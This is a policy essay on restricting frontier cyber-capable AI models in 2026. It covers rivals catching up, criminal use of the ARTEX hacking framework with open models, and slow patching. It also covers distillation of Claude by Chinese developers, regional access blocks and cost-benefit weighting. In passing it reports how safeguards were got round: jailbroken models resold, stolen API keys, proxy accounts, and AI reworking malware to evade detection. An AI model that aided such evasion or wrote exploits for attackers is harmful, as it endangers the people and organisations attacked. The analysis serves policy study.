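Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. In the example, the regime would survive if the cost stopped falling, if a lower cost did not attract more groups, or if the enforcement bill stayed within the budget. These conditions are specific to the example and are not Sytsma's formal statement. A single government has little power over the cost, because researchers and chip makers all over the world drive it down, but it has more power over the other two conditions.

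Export controls and rules on cloud access therefore work for a limited time, and Sytsma doubts that they can contain a capability permanently. Governments should use that time to build defences against the later steps between capability and harm, especially around the specific inputs needed to cause harm, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available. This advice seems to suit biology better than hacking. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials and a laboratory, whereas a hacker mostly needs a computer and a poorly protected target, both of which are plentiful.

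### How quickly other models caught up

The framework doesn't specify how long the period lasts for any given model. For Mythos Preview, the best public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If other developers kept to the trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's April level around November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

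At least one developer, OpenAI, caught up faster. Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage operations, according to Epoch AI, which confirmed that different companies' scores are comparable. OpenAI nearly matched that score within three months with GPT-5.6 Sol (27%) and doubled it within five with GPT-6 Astra (59%), assuming the test did not change in the meantime. But OpenAI put filters on both models, so neither was a full substitute for someone who could not get past them.

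In June, Anthropic forecast that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release their models without safeguards against misuse. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

Open-weight models matter more for misusers, because whoever runs one can remove its safeguards. In June, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that such models could soon match Mythos and OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. In July, researchers told Axios that open-weight models were approaching the leading companies' cyber capabilities, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* calls two Chinese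 open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, comparable to the best closed American ones. That is a commentator's general judgment and doesn't establish that either model could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws but not clearly better at finding them. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for flaws, partly using credits from Anthropic. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that other AI tools had already searched.

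The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The security company Semgrep tested whether open models could repeat Mythos Preview's work and found that finding flaws was orders of magnitude harder than verifying them, according to Resilient Cyber. A model that can confirm a flaw when shown the right page of code may never find it in a million lines. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore probably denied attackers considerable help with writing exploits, but less help with finding flaws in code that other tools had already checked.

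### The attacks of autumn 2026

By autumn, cheap open models and illicitly resold access were good enough substitutes for ordinary break-ins, and they were behind the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported. The FBI's notice of 13 November concerned ARTEX, the free break-in program, which works with whichever model its user connects. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the FBI's finding that attackers mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These were capable and fairly cheap, and had no visible safeguards against requests framed as penetration testing. Attackers weighed price along with ability, which is consistent with Sytsma's model.

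The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. It also described an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 client accounts, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* mentions only attempted sign-ins.

Attackers also used closed models. The security company CrowdStrike believes that the suspect in the South Korean attacks used Anthropic's Claude Code alongside ARTEX (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). Amazon recorded a large campaign in which thieves stole keys to AI models and used those models to search for more keys (The Vanguard USA, *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). A thief with a stolen key pays nothing for the model and avoids any identity check, because the key's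 owner has already passed it. The model's own safeguards still apply, though, so a key stolen from a vetted security firm would be worth much more to an attacker than an ordinary customer's.

ARTEX shows that withdrawing software achieves little once people have copies. Its developer took it offline on 8 October, about three months after releasing it, but copies and variants kept circulating, along with a paid version. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that by early November, Check Point researchers had identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel.

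Japan's figures rose most sharply. Companies there reported 830 cases of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* puts the September total at 303, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October.

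Part of that jump may come from how the regulator counts. Companies must report a breach within days of discovering it, so the figures reflect when breaches were discovered, which can be long after the attacks. One attack on a cloud provider can also affect many companies. NDTV Profit's *Millions Of Records, Dozens Of Companies* describes a reported ransomware attack on the provider IDC Frontier that hit 495 client companies and local governments. If half of them had filed their own reports in early October, that attack would account for about 250 of the 830. The article also notes that nobody has shown AI was responsible for every incident.

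British counts of the most serious incidents fell instead, although they stop just before the autumn rise. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, down from the 204 that CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* gives for the year before. A 61% fall would be surprising while AI was making attacks cheaper. But The Record reported in 2026 that the agency was handling four major incidents a week, or about 200 a year, so the NCSC may have changed what it counts.

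### Did the restrictions fail?

Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that safeguards on the big companies' models will not work in the long term, because people can run smaller open models, alone or together, on their own computers. The safeguards already seem ineffective against simple break-ins. According to UA.News, the autumn attackers did not even need to exploit known, unpatched flaws, because organisations had for years neglected simpler weaknesses such as guessable passwords.

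But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was worried about exploits for unknown flaws, not password guessing, and the autumn attackers mostly did without such exploits. The restrictions may have kept these exploits from criminals and made the wave smaller, or criminals may have had no use for them while easier ways in were so common. The NCSC's annual report supports the second explanation, because the NCSC expects attackers to use AI more to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

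ARTEX came out in July, and attackers were using it by August. Many of them may have lacked free software to connect a model to hacking tools, since the timing suggests that models were not the main obstacle. If so, a developer that compares only models will overestimate how long its restriction works, because a weaker model with better software can be an adequate substitute.

Researchers can't settle this question because they can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April 2026. Attackers' own records could bring them closer to an answer. Shivam reports that Check Point gained access to the databases of 10 badly configured ARTEX installations. If records like these showed, for example, that attackers using closed models broke into 30 of every 100 similar targets and those using DeepSeek broke into 28, then blocking the closed models would barely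 reduce attackers' success in this kind of attack. The comparison would need to account for attackers' skill, because better attackers may choose better models.

A second test will become possible when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Suppose that in the following months, attacks that use new exploits rise from 20 a month to 60, while attacks that need only a password rise from 300 to 330. Password attacks grew by 10%, so exploit attacks would probably have reached about 22 without the new model, and the restriction had postponed the other 38. If exploit attacks do not jump, investigators should check whether the likely victims patched their systems during the delay. Patching would mean that defenders had prevented the harm, and without it, attackers probably never wanted the capability much.

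Until someone makes such comparisons, the most reasonable reading is that restrictions did little to prevent simple break-ins, because attackers had substitutes for the restricted models, and may have delayed more advanced attacks by an unknown amount.

### Patching during the head start

How much harm the delay prevents depends on how fast defenders fix the vulnerabilities they find, and so far they have been slow. Fortune (2026) reported in April that defenders had patched less than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. The table gives later counts.

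| When | What Anthropic or its partners had found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 530 serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 75 (14%) |
| Spring 2026 | 1,596 verified open-source flaws of any severity | About 6% |
| October 2026 | About 135,000 flaws of all kinds | Over 9,300 patches (about 7%) |

The May figures come from Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* and the October figures from Punto Informatico. The percentages don't show a trend, because each row covers different software. Maintainers seem to repair serious flaws first. But even if every patch in the October count had fixed one of the roughly 33,000 serious flaws, more than 70% of those flaws would still have been open.

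The spring figure comes from a study by the security firm Tuskira. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programme produced about 25 verified flaws a day, while maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5. At that pace, repairing the remaining 1,500 would take nearly three years, even if nobody found another. Tuskira calls its 6% figure a lower bound because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

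Half of the maintainers acknowledged a report within about five hours, but the average serious flaw took two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports.

A patch also doesn't protect anyone until they install it. Tuskira estimates that a typical company takes three to five months after a private report to repair its systems, because it has to wait for a public notice and then test the update. If the head start lasts six months, only flaws reported in the first one to three months will be repaired before it ends. If it lasts a year, flaws reported in the first seven to nine months will be. In the example of 1,000 flaws, many of the 600 that defenders wrote patches for might still be open on thousands of machines.

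Those machines may be in more danger after the patch than before it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to be slow, specialist work. Anthropic notes that the WannaCry worm appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Anthropic gave its models 18 security patches for Firefox. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about twelve hours, while Opus 4.8 produced two. The first exploit was ready within an hour of the patch becoming public, 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox shipped.

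Keeping such a model from attackers therefore protects people who are slow to install updates, but only until a substitute arrives. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The autumn attackers had not needed unpatched flaws, so the increase may still be to come.

Some defenders made good use of the time. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla controls its own code and Firefox updates itself, so most users were protected without doing anything. A hospital that runs old equipment has neither advantage. According to Aspen Digital, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged executives in June to act within months rather than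 years.

On 8 October, six months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that although its partners had found many flaws, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws had become easier than ever, but checking and repairing them remained the slowest steps. The company now offers open-source projects free regular scans with proposed patches, and sends engineers to help operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. The patches should save volunteers some work, but they will not reduce the weeks a company spends testing an update, and the engineers can visit only a small share of the organisations that need them.

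## What restrictions do to rival and allied states

Some restrictions aim to prolong a head start by stopping foreign competitors from copying the leading model. The intended target is often a rival state, but the restrictions also block its citizens and private firms, few of which have anything to do with espionage or weapons. Third countries, many of them US allies, rely on foreign models and can lose access because of a dispute between an American company and the US government.

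### What a rival state gains from access

China and Russia already have expert hackers, so a model may add little to their skill, but it can save them time and let the same number of people attack more targets. Recent cases suggest that established state hackers do benefit from AI. Anterola and colleagues assumed that they get no benefit, and therefore put the added harm from state attackers close to zero.

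Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that the company links to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Spies normally have to rebuild their tools whenever security software starts detecting those tools. This group used AI agents to check whether its malicious software was being detected and to rework it until it no longer was. People intervened mainly to adjust the process.

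To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group's attack tool works for 20 days before security software detects it. If programmers need another 20 days to rebuild it, the group has a working tool half the time. If AI rebuilds it in one day, that rises to about 95% (20 ÷ 21). The group could then launch nearly twice as many attacks, even if each one were no more likely to succeed. Tests that measure only how often a model completes an attack, such as AISI's simulated network, don't measure this kind of help.

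AI can also help a small team work on a larger scale. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations and included at least two undergraduates. One of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. Anthropic does not say that a government directed the group, although some of the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities.

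These are Anthropic's most notable cases, not typical ones, and the company cannot know what the groups would have achieved with another model. All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the public can use in supported countries. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Withholding Mythos may have denied state hackers some extra capability, but they got substantial help from the publicly available models.

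### Training on another model's answers

A state with its own AI companies can also benefit from a foreign model's answers through distillation, in which developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers from training competing models this way without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and given totals for five of them.

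| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba accounts for about 80% of the total, but the counts cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half Alibaba's rate.

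Experts disagree about how much this copying helps Chinese developers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation can transfer selected skills to smaller models that cost less to run, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore overstates the case when he says, in Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*, that China is in effect stealing the weights of the best American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

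Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, which draws on The Economist, says Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones and that the gap could be almost twice as long without distillation. If so, stopping distillation could give defenders up to six more months before Chinese open-weight models match a dangerous capability.

Realtid also reports Anthropic's estimate that countermeasures have so far cut the collection of answers by 90–99%, though the effect may not last. Even a 99% cut might leave enough to be useful, since 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million. In a July study, training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model raised a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Improving a leading model would probably take more examples, or better ones.

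Restrictions on particular models seem to have worked better. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber capabilities but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are open only to vetted users.

Relying on distillation also has a drawback for Chinese developers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's AI division from training on other companies' models. One reported reason was fear of the White House's reaction. Another was that distillation helps a company catch up with its rivals but makes it hard to overtake them. A fully effective block on distillation might therefore push more Chinese developers towards original research.

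Ordinary customers bore some of the harm. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Some requests contained internal company code and working passwords. So people who had chosen a Chinese model sent private data to an American company without knowing it.

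### What regional blocks deny

Anthropic already barred companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from buying its services before it tightened its rules in September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But Chinese companies were still using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule also bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force Chinese companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude to build military applications or train competing models.

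The rule applies however a customer uses the model. If a Chinese company bought 51% of a carmaker in Gothenburg, a Swedish engineer who designs its brakes would lose access to Claude, while a Chinese engineer at a Swedish-owned rival in Gothenburg would keep it. Anthropic has said that its concern is the Chinese Communist Party and that it does not want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, but a block based on location or ownership cannot separate the party from the people.

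An Anthropic executive put the revenue cost of blocking sales to Chinese firms at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The block was therefore more than symbolic, but the figure covers only Anthropic's loss. Nobody has measured what customers lost, which is the difference between Claude and the best model they could still use.

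The rule probably hurt honest customers more than dishonest ones, because a subsidiary that buys Claude under its own name has to stop, while a developer that uses false identities can continue. The rule made copying harder but did not stop it, since all the copying that Anthropic reported in 2026 took place after it came into force. The developers mostly used proxy services, which resell access from networks of fake or stolen accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

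### ChatGPT in countries where it is prohibited

The best evidence on ordinary professionals in blocked countries is about scientists. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) estimated how often researchers used ChatGPT to write the abstracts of scientific papers. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release. They then trained a classifier to tell the original and polished versions apart, partly by words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They ran the classifier on preprints, papers scientists post online before a journal publishes them. They counted a preprint as coming from a restricted country only if none of its authors had legal access.

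By August 2023, the classifier flagged about 12.6% of all preprints, 22.3% of those from China, and 11.1% of those from countries where ChatGPT was permitted. The next table shows the difference between restricted and permitted countries in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error in brackets. A positive number means more use where ChatGPT was prohibited. The first two rows are adjusted for subject and month.

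| Preprints compared | First ten weeks after launch | November 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 (±1.8) | +7.9 (±1.4) |
| Mainly computing, mathematics and physics | −2.1 (±2.5) | +2.2 (±1.6) |
| Only Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 (±2.2) | +2.2 (±1.6) |

Bao and colleagues looked separately at the first ten weeks because ChatGPT had no major public competitor then. They found no clear difference, but the test was weak because few people were using ChatGPT. The classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of biology preprints from before ChatGPT existed, and its estimate for a typical preprint from a permitted country just after the launch was only 2.6%.

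The longer period also includes seven months after Baidu's Ernie Bot, a legal Chinese alternative, opened to the public, so some of the flagged abstracts may have come from models like that. The August 2023 comparison is more convincing because the general public in China could not use Ernie Bot until the end of that month. False alarms do not explain the gap either, because they were about equally common for both groups in biology and more common for permitted countries in the other subjects.

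The prohibition probably did not make ChatGPT more attractive. Scientists who write in a second language have more use for it, so the researchers also compared Asian countries with each other. But Chinese scientists may have wanted it more than Japanese or South Korean scientists did, and might have used it even more if it had been legal. The study therefore shows that the block did not keep use low, but the block may still have reduced it. The researchers also measured only abstracts, so the study would underestimate use in permitted countries if scientists there used ChatGPT mainly for programming.

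Scientists are probably better at getting round a block than most people, and have stronger reasons to try. Bao and colleagues point out that sellers quickly began offering accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy access. Suppose these cost $10 a month. A scientist who would pay $200 for help with English buys them, while a student who would pay $8 goes without. The block then excludes the student and hardly affects a well-funded laboratory or an intelligence agency. Nobody has tested this directly for ordinary users, but earlier research on digital piracy suggests that restrictions deter casual users more than professionals.

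People who get round a block on access also take risks. Some proxy services record customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. Anthropic found one group that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model and stole their login details. Anthropic may ask users whose accounts appear to be in unsupported countries for proof of identity, so getting round the block is probably harder now than in 2023.

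### Which allies received Mythos

Britain was among the first foreign countries to get access to Mythos. The UK's AISI had tested the model by April 2026, while Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, had held talks with Anthropic but had no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give UK financial institutions access within a week. A day later, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named Razorpay and Pine Labs among the Indian companies asking to test it on their own systems.

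European banks, software companies and governments were still waiting for access to Anthropic's model in May, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI had shared GPT-5.5-Cyber with EU authorities days earlier. In June, Anthropic expanded access to organisations in at least 14 friendly countries, including Germany, France, Japan and India, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. ENISA was to be the first EU body with access.

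The US order of 12 June came ten days after the expansion. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes it as the first export control on specific AI models. ENISA could not get access, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

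Britain also lost some of its advantage that month. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic launched the model without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations received it. This was reportedly the first time AISI had missed a major model. UK officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, but Anthropic gave no explanation, and OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra shortly before. One missed launch does not establish a policy, but if withholding models from AISI became one, people in other countries who rely on its published tests would also lose out.

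### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that governments increasingly treat access to frontier models as a matter of national security that a few officials can decide with little public debate. It predicts three consequences.

The first concern is fragmentation, because each developer and government sets its own access levels, often without published criteria or a way to appeal. The EU's AI Act gives regulators a public legal basis for examining a model, while the US executive order relies on a classified threshold. Europe's experience supports this concern. The EU got OpenAI's cyber model before Anthropic's, and AISI tested Astra but not Mythos 5.1.

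RUSI's second concern is that restrictions exclude people in every country except the United States, who it expects will turn to their own models or to Chinese ones. This overstates the exclusion, because organisations in more than 15 countries joined Project Glasswing. However, their access was less reliable than American organisations' access, and some American organisations got Mythos 5 back first after the June order.

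RUSI uses "capture" to mean that governments can shape what companies sell and to whom. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone with Washington and has little power to refuse. Common rules would make it easier for companies to resist demands that go beyond those rules. The June order is a clear example of government pressure. It is less clear whether the Mythos 5.1 decision is one, because nobody has shown that officials asked Anthropic to leave AISI out.

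### The risk of always being a step behind

In his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht predicts that middle powers (countries with some influence but no frontier developer) will get new models late and on worse terms. He expects US security agencies to get access to a new model first, followed by trusted defenders, most of them American, and then companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would wait months, often for a more limited product, and by then the next model would be going through the same process.

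Suppose developers release a new generation of models every six months and a country receives each one four months late. The country is then a generation behind two-thirds of the time. If developers start releasing a generation every four months, the country is always a generation behind, even though the delay is still four months.

Leicht gives two reasons besides security why the US might limit other countries' access. First, computing power is scarce, so serving another country costs far more than selling another software licence. Second, the US government may use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks. He also expected the newest models to keep getting more expensive, but so far Mythos has not. Its latest version costs about a third as much per input token as the first.

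How much a delay matters depends on whom a country is competing with. A bank in Frankfurt needs defences that match its attackers' tools, so the delay may do it little harm if the attackers are waiting too. A Frankfurt software company that competes with one in California is worse off immediately. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford, quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. She favours smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

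Leicht accepts that there are security reasons to give defenders a model first. He proposes that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models. A company that broke the agreement could be left with an expensive data centre and no power, so it would have a strong reason to object if Washington tried to cut off access. But data-centre operators will not always lobby for open access. Amazon, one of the largest, gave a warning that helped to set off the June order.

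### What allies gain from restrictions

Allies can benefit from a restriction even when they have no access, because they install the same software updates as everyone else. Anthropic says that most of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. Allies may also have more to lose from misuse than Americans. The Russian-linked group mostly attacked Ukraine and other European countries, so those countries would have gained most from keeping the group off Claude.

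This is a good argument for keeping attackers out but a weaker one for excluding allies, since a developer can block a Russian spy agency and still admit Germany's BSI. The main security reason to leave out the BSI is that someone could steal its access or an employee could misuse it. Shared updates also do not protect software that only one country uses, such as its tax system.

### Whether countries turned elsewhere

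After the June order, politicians across Europe called for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computing power and data under their own control. Nolan reports that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. The European Commission had already proposed investing about €422 billion over ten years in chips, data centres, AI and software, but had not confirmed how it would pay for this. RUSI reports that a British industry group also announced plans for a fully sovereign frontier model.

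Other countries have chosen open-weight or regional models. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America, and that Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Regional models include Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia.

These examples do not show that restrictions caused the change. Latam-GPT's announcement in February and the EU plan of 3 June both came before the order. Price, language and control over data are also good reasons to choose such models. To measure the order's effect, researchers could compare contracts that governments signed before and after June, and ask officials which American models they had considered. So far, the evidence that allies want to depend less on the United States is much stronger than the evidence that they have managed to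 do so.

A government that chooses Qwen may also get some of Claude's abilities. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and warns that a copied model does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese models may also come with conditions. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or an API. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent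 misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies before exporting them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

Anthropic's regional blocks stop people from using a model on the company's servers, while China's draft leaves such use open but restricts moving the technology abroad. A hospital in Nairobi that has already downloaded a Qwen model could keep running it. A ministry in Jakarta that wanted a Chinese company to install an unreleased model in the ministry's data centre might need Beijing's approval. The ministry could use the same model through an API without a licence, but its data would then go to the provider, which could later cut off access.

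## Comparing costs and benefits across groups

A delayed release can deprive a penetration tester of her best tool, make a German agency wait months for the same model, and spare a hospital an attack it never learns about. Deciding whether the delay is worthwhile requires comparing these effects by group as well as in total, because a total can hide a heavy loss to a small group when many other people each gain a little.

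### A row for each group

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer holds back a new model for three months. The model would have been worth $2 a month more than existing models to each of ten million ordinary users, and $200 a month more to each of 50,000 security workers who have not passed any vetting. The delay costs the ordinary users $60 million in total and the security workers $30 million.

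The main benefit of a delay is that attackers have to wait too. By the earlier estimate, withholding Mythos Preview prevents about $12 billion of harm a year, or $3 billion a quarter. In practice, a delay may prevent only a small part of that, because some attackers find substitutes or steal access. Preventing 1% of the quarterly harm is worth $30 million.

| Group | Loss | Gain | Certainty | Say in the decision |
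|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | $6 each, $60 million in all | Little as users | Moderate | None, but they can switch |
| Unvetted security workers | $600 each, $30 million in all | Little | Moderate | Little beyond public complaints |
| Vetted defenders | Time spent on checks | A lead over attackers and competitors | Moderate | Some, through contact with the developer |
| The developer | Three months of sales | Less blame for misuse, more control | High, but only the developer sees the figures | Makes the decision |
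| Foreign governments and firms | Later access, more dependence | Shared software repairs | Low | Little |
| Potential victims | Attacks that excluded defenders would have stopped | $30 million for each 1% of harm prevented | Low | None |

The table has no row for misusers, because losing the chance to commit fraud is no reason to oppose a restriction. Their behaviour still determines how much potential victims gain from the restriction.

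*Circular A-4*, from the Office of Management and Budget, is the official guidance for US agencies on comparisons like this. The 2023 version, since revoked, warned that a poor choice of groups can hide an effect. If a rule affects only the poorest tenth of households, an average for the poorest quarter makes the effect look smaller. Likewise, a single row for "legitimate users" would show an average loss of about $9, which is misleading for both groups.

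OMB also told agencies to work out who ultimately bears a cost. If a security firm loses $600 per worker and recovers $200 of it by charging clients more, the assessor should move $200 to the clients' row and leave $400 with the firm. Listing $600 for the firm and $200 for the clients would count $200 twice.

Some effects, such as a country's dependence on decisions made in Washington, can't sensibly be priced. OMB recommended a summary table for these that highlights the most important ones, based for instance on how certain they are, how many people they affect and whether they are reversible. The rows for groups with no say need the most careful checking, because nobody from those groups will point out a mistake.

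### Ways to judge the table

The simplest test is whether total benefits exceed total costs. The delay costs $90 million, so it breaks even if it prevents 3% of the $3 billion in harm. But the $3 billion is doubtful. If ransomware damage is as low as payment records suggest, the yearly figure falls to about $4 billion, and the delay has to prevent 9% of the harm to break even.

This test treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, as the 2003 version of Circular A-4 does. The 2003 version asks agencies to describe separately how costs and benefits fall on different groups. According to Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*, past administrations paid only "lip service" to distribution. The 2023 version gave agencies much more detailed advice and allowed them to give extra weight to people with lower incomes:

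weight = (group's median income ÷ national median income)^−1.4

A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.64, so a $100 loss counts as about $264. A group with twice the median income gets a weight of about 0.38. In the next table, the security workers get these weights and everyone else gets a weight of 1.

| Security workers' income | Their weighted loss | Break-even share of harm |
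|---|---|---|
| Half the median | $79 million | 4.6% |
| The median | $30 million | 3.0% |
| Twice the median | $11 million | 2.4% |

Income weights can make the delay look better even though each security worker loses 100 times as much as an ordinary user, because many security workers are well paid and the formula doesn't adjust for how few alternatives they have. OMB also required agencies to weight benefits the same way as costs, but few assessors will know the incomes of people who might be spared a cyberattack.

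Economists disagree about these weights. Equitable Growth (2025) argues that they correct a bias against poorer people, for whom a dollar matters more, and that many agencies could apply them without much trouble. Blomquist, an economist who reviewed OMB's draft, wanted weighted totals only as a supplement to unweighted ones, because a single number can hide the size of the benefit and who receives it. Blomquist's position is more practical for access restrictions because the income data are so poor. An assessor can publish both totals and explain any difference.

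US agencies had little time to try the distributional weights in the 2023 version of Circular A-4. That version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, the White House executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) told OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Both versions are guidance for federal regulations, so a company that restricts its own model does not have to follow either.

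A third way to judge the delay is to limit how much anyone may lose. With a limit of $100 per person, the delay would be unacceptable whatever its total benefit, because security workers lose $600 each, although ordinary users lose only $6. The developer would have to admit more security workers, pay them or shorten the delay. The limit should apply to each person, because a limit of $50 million per group would protect the ordinary users but not the security workers.

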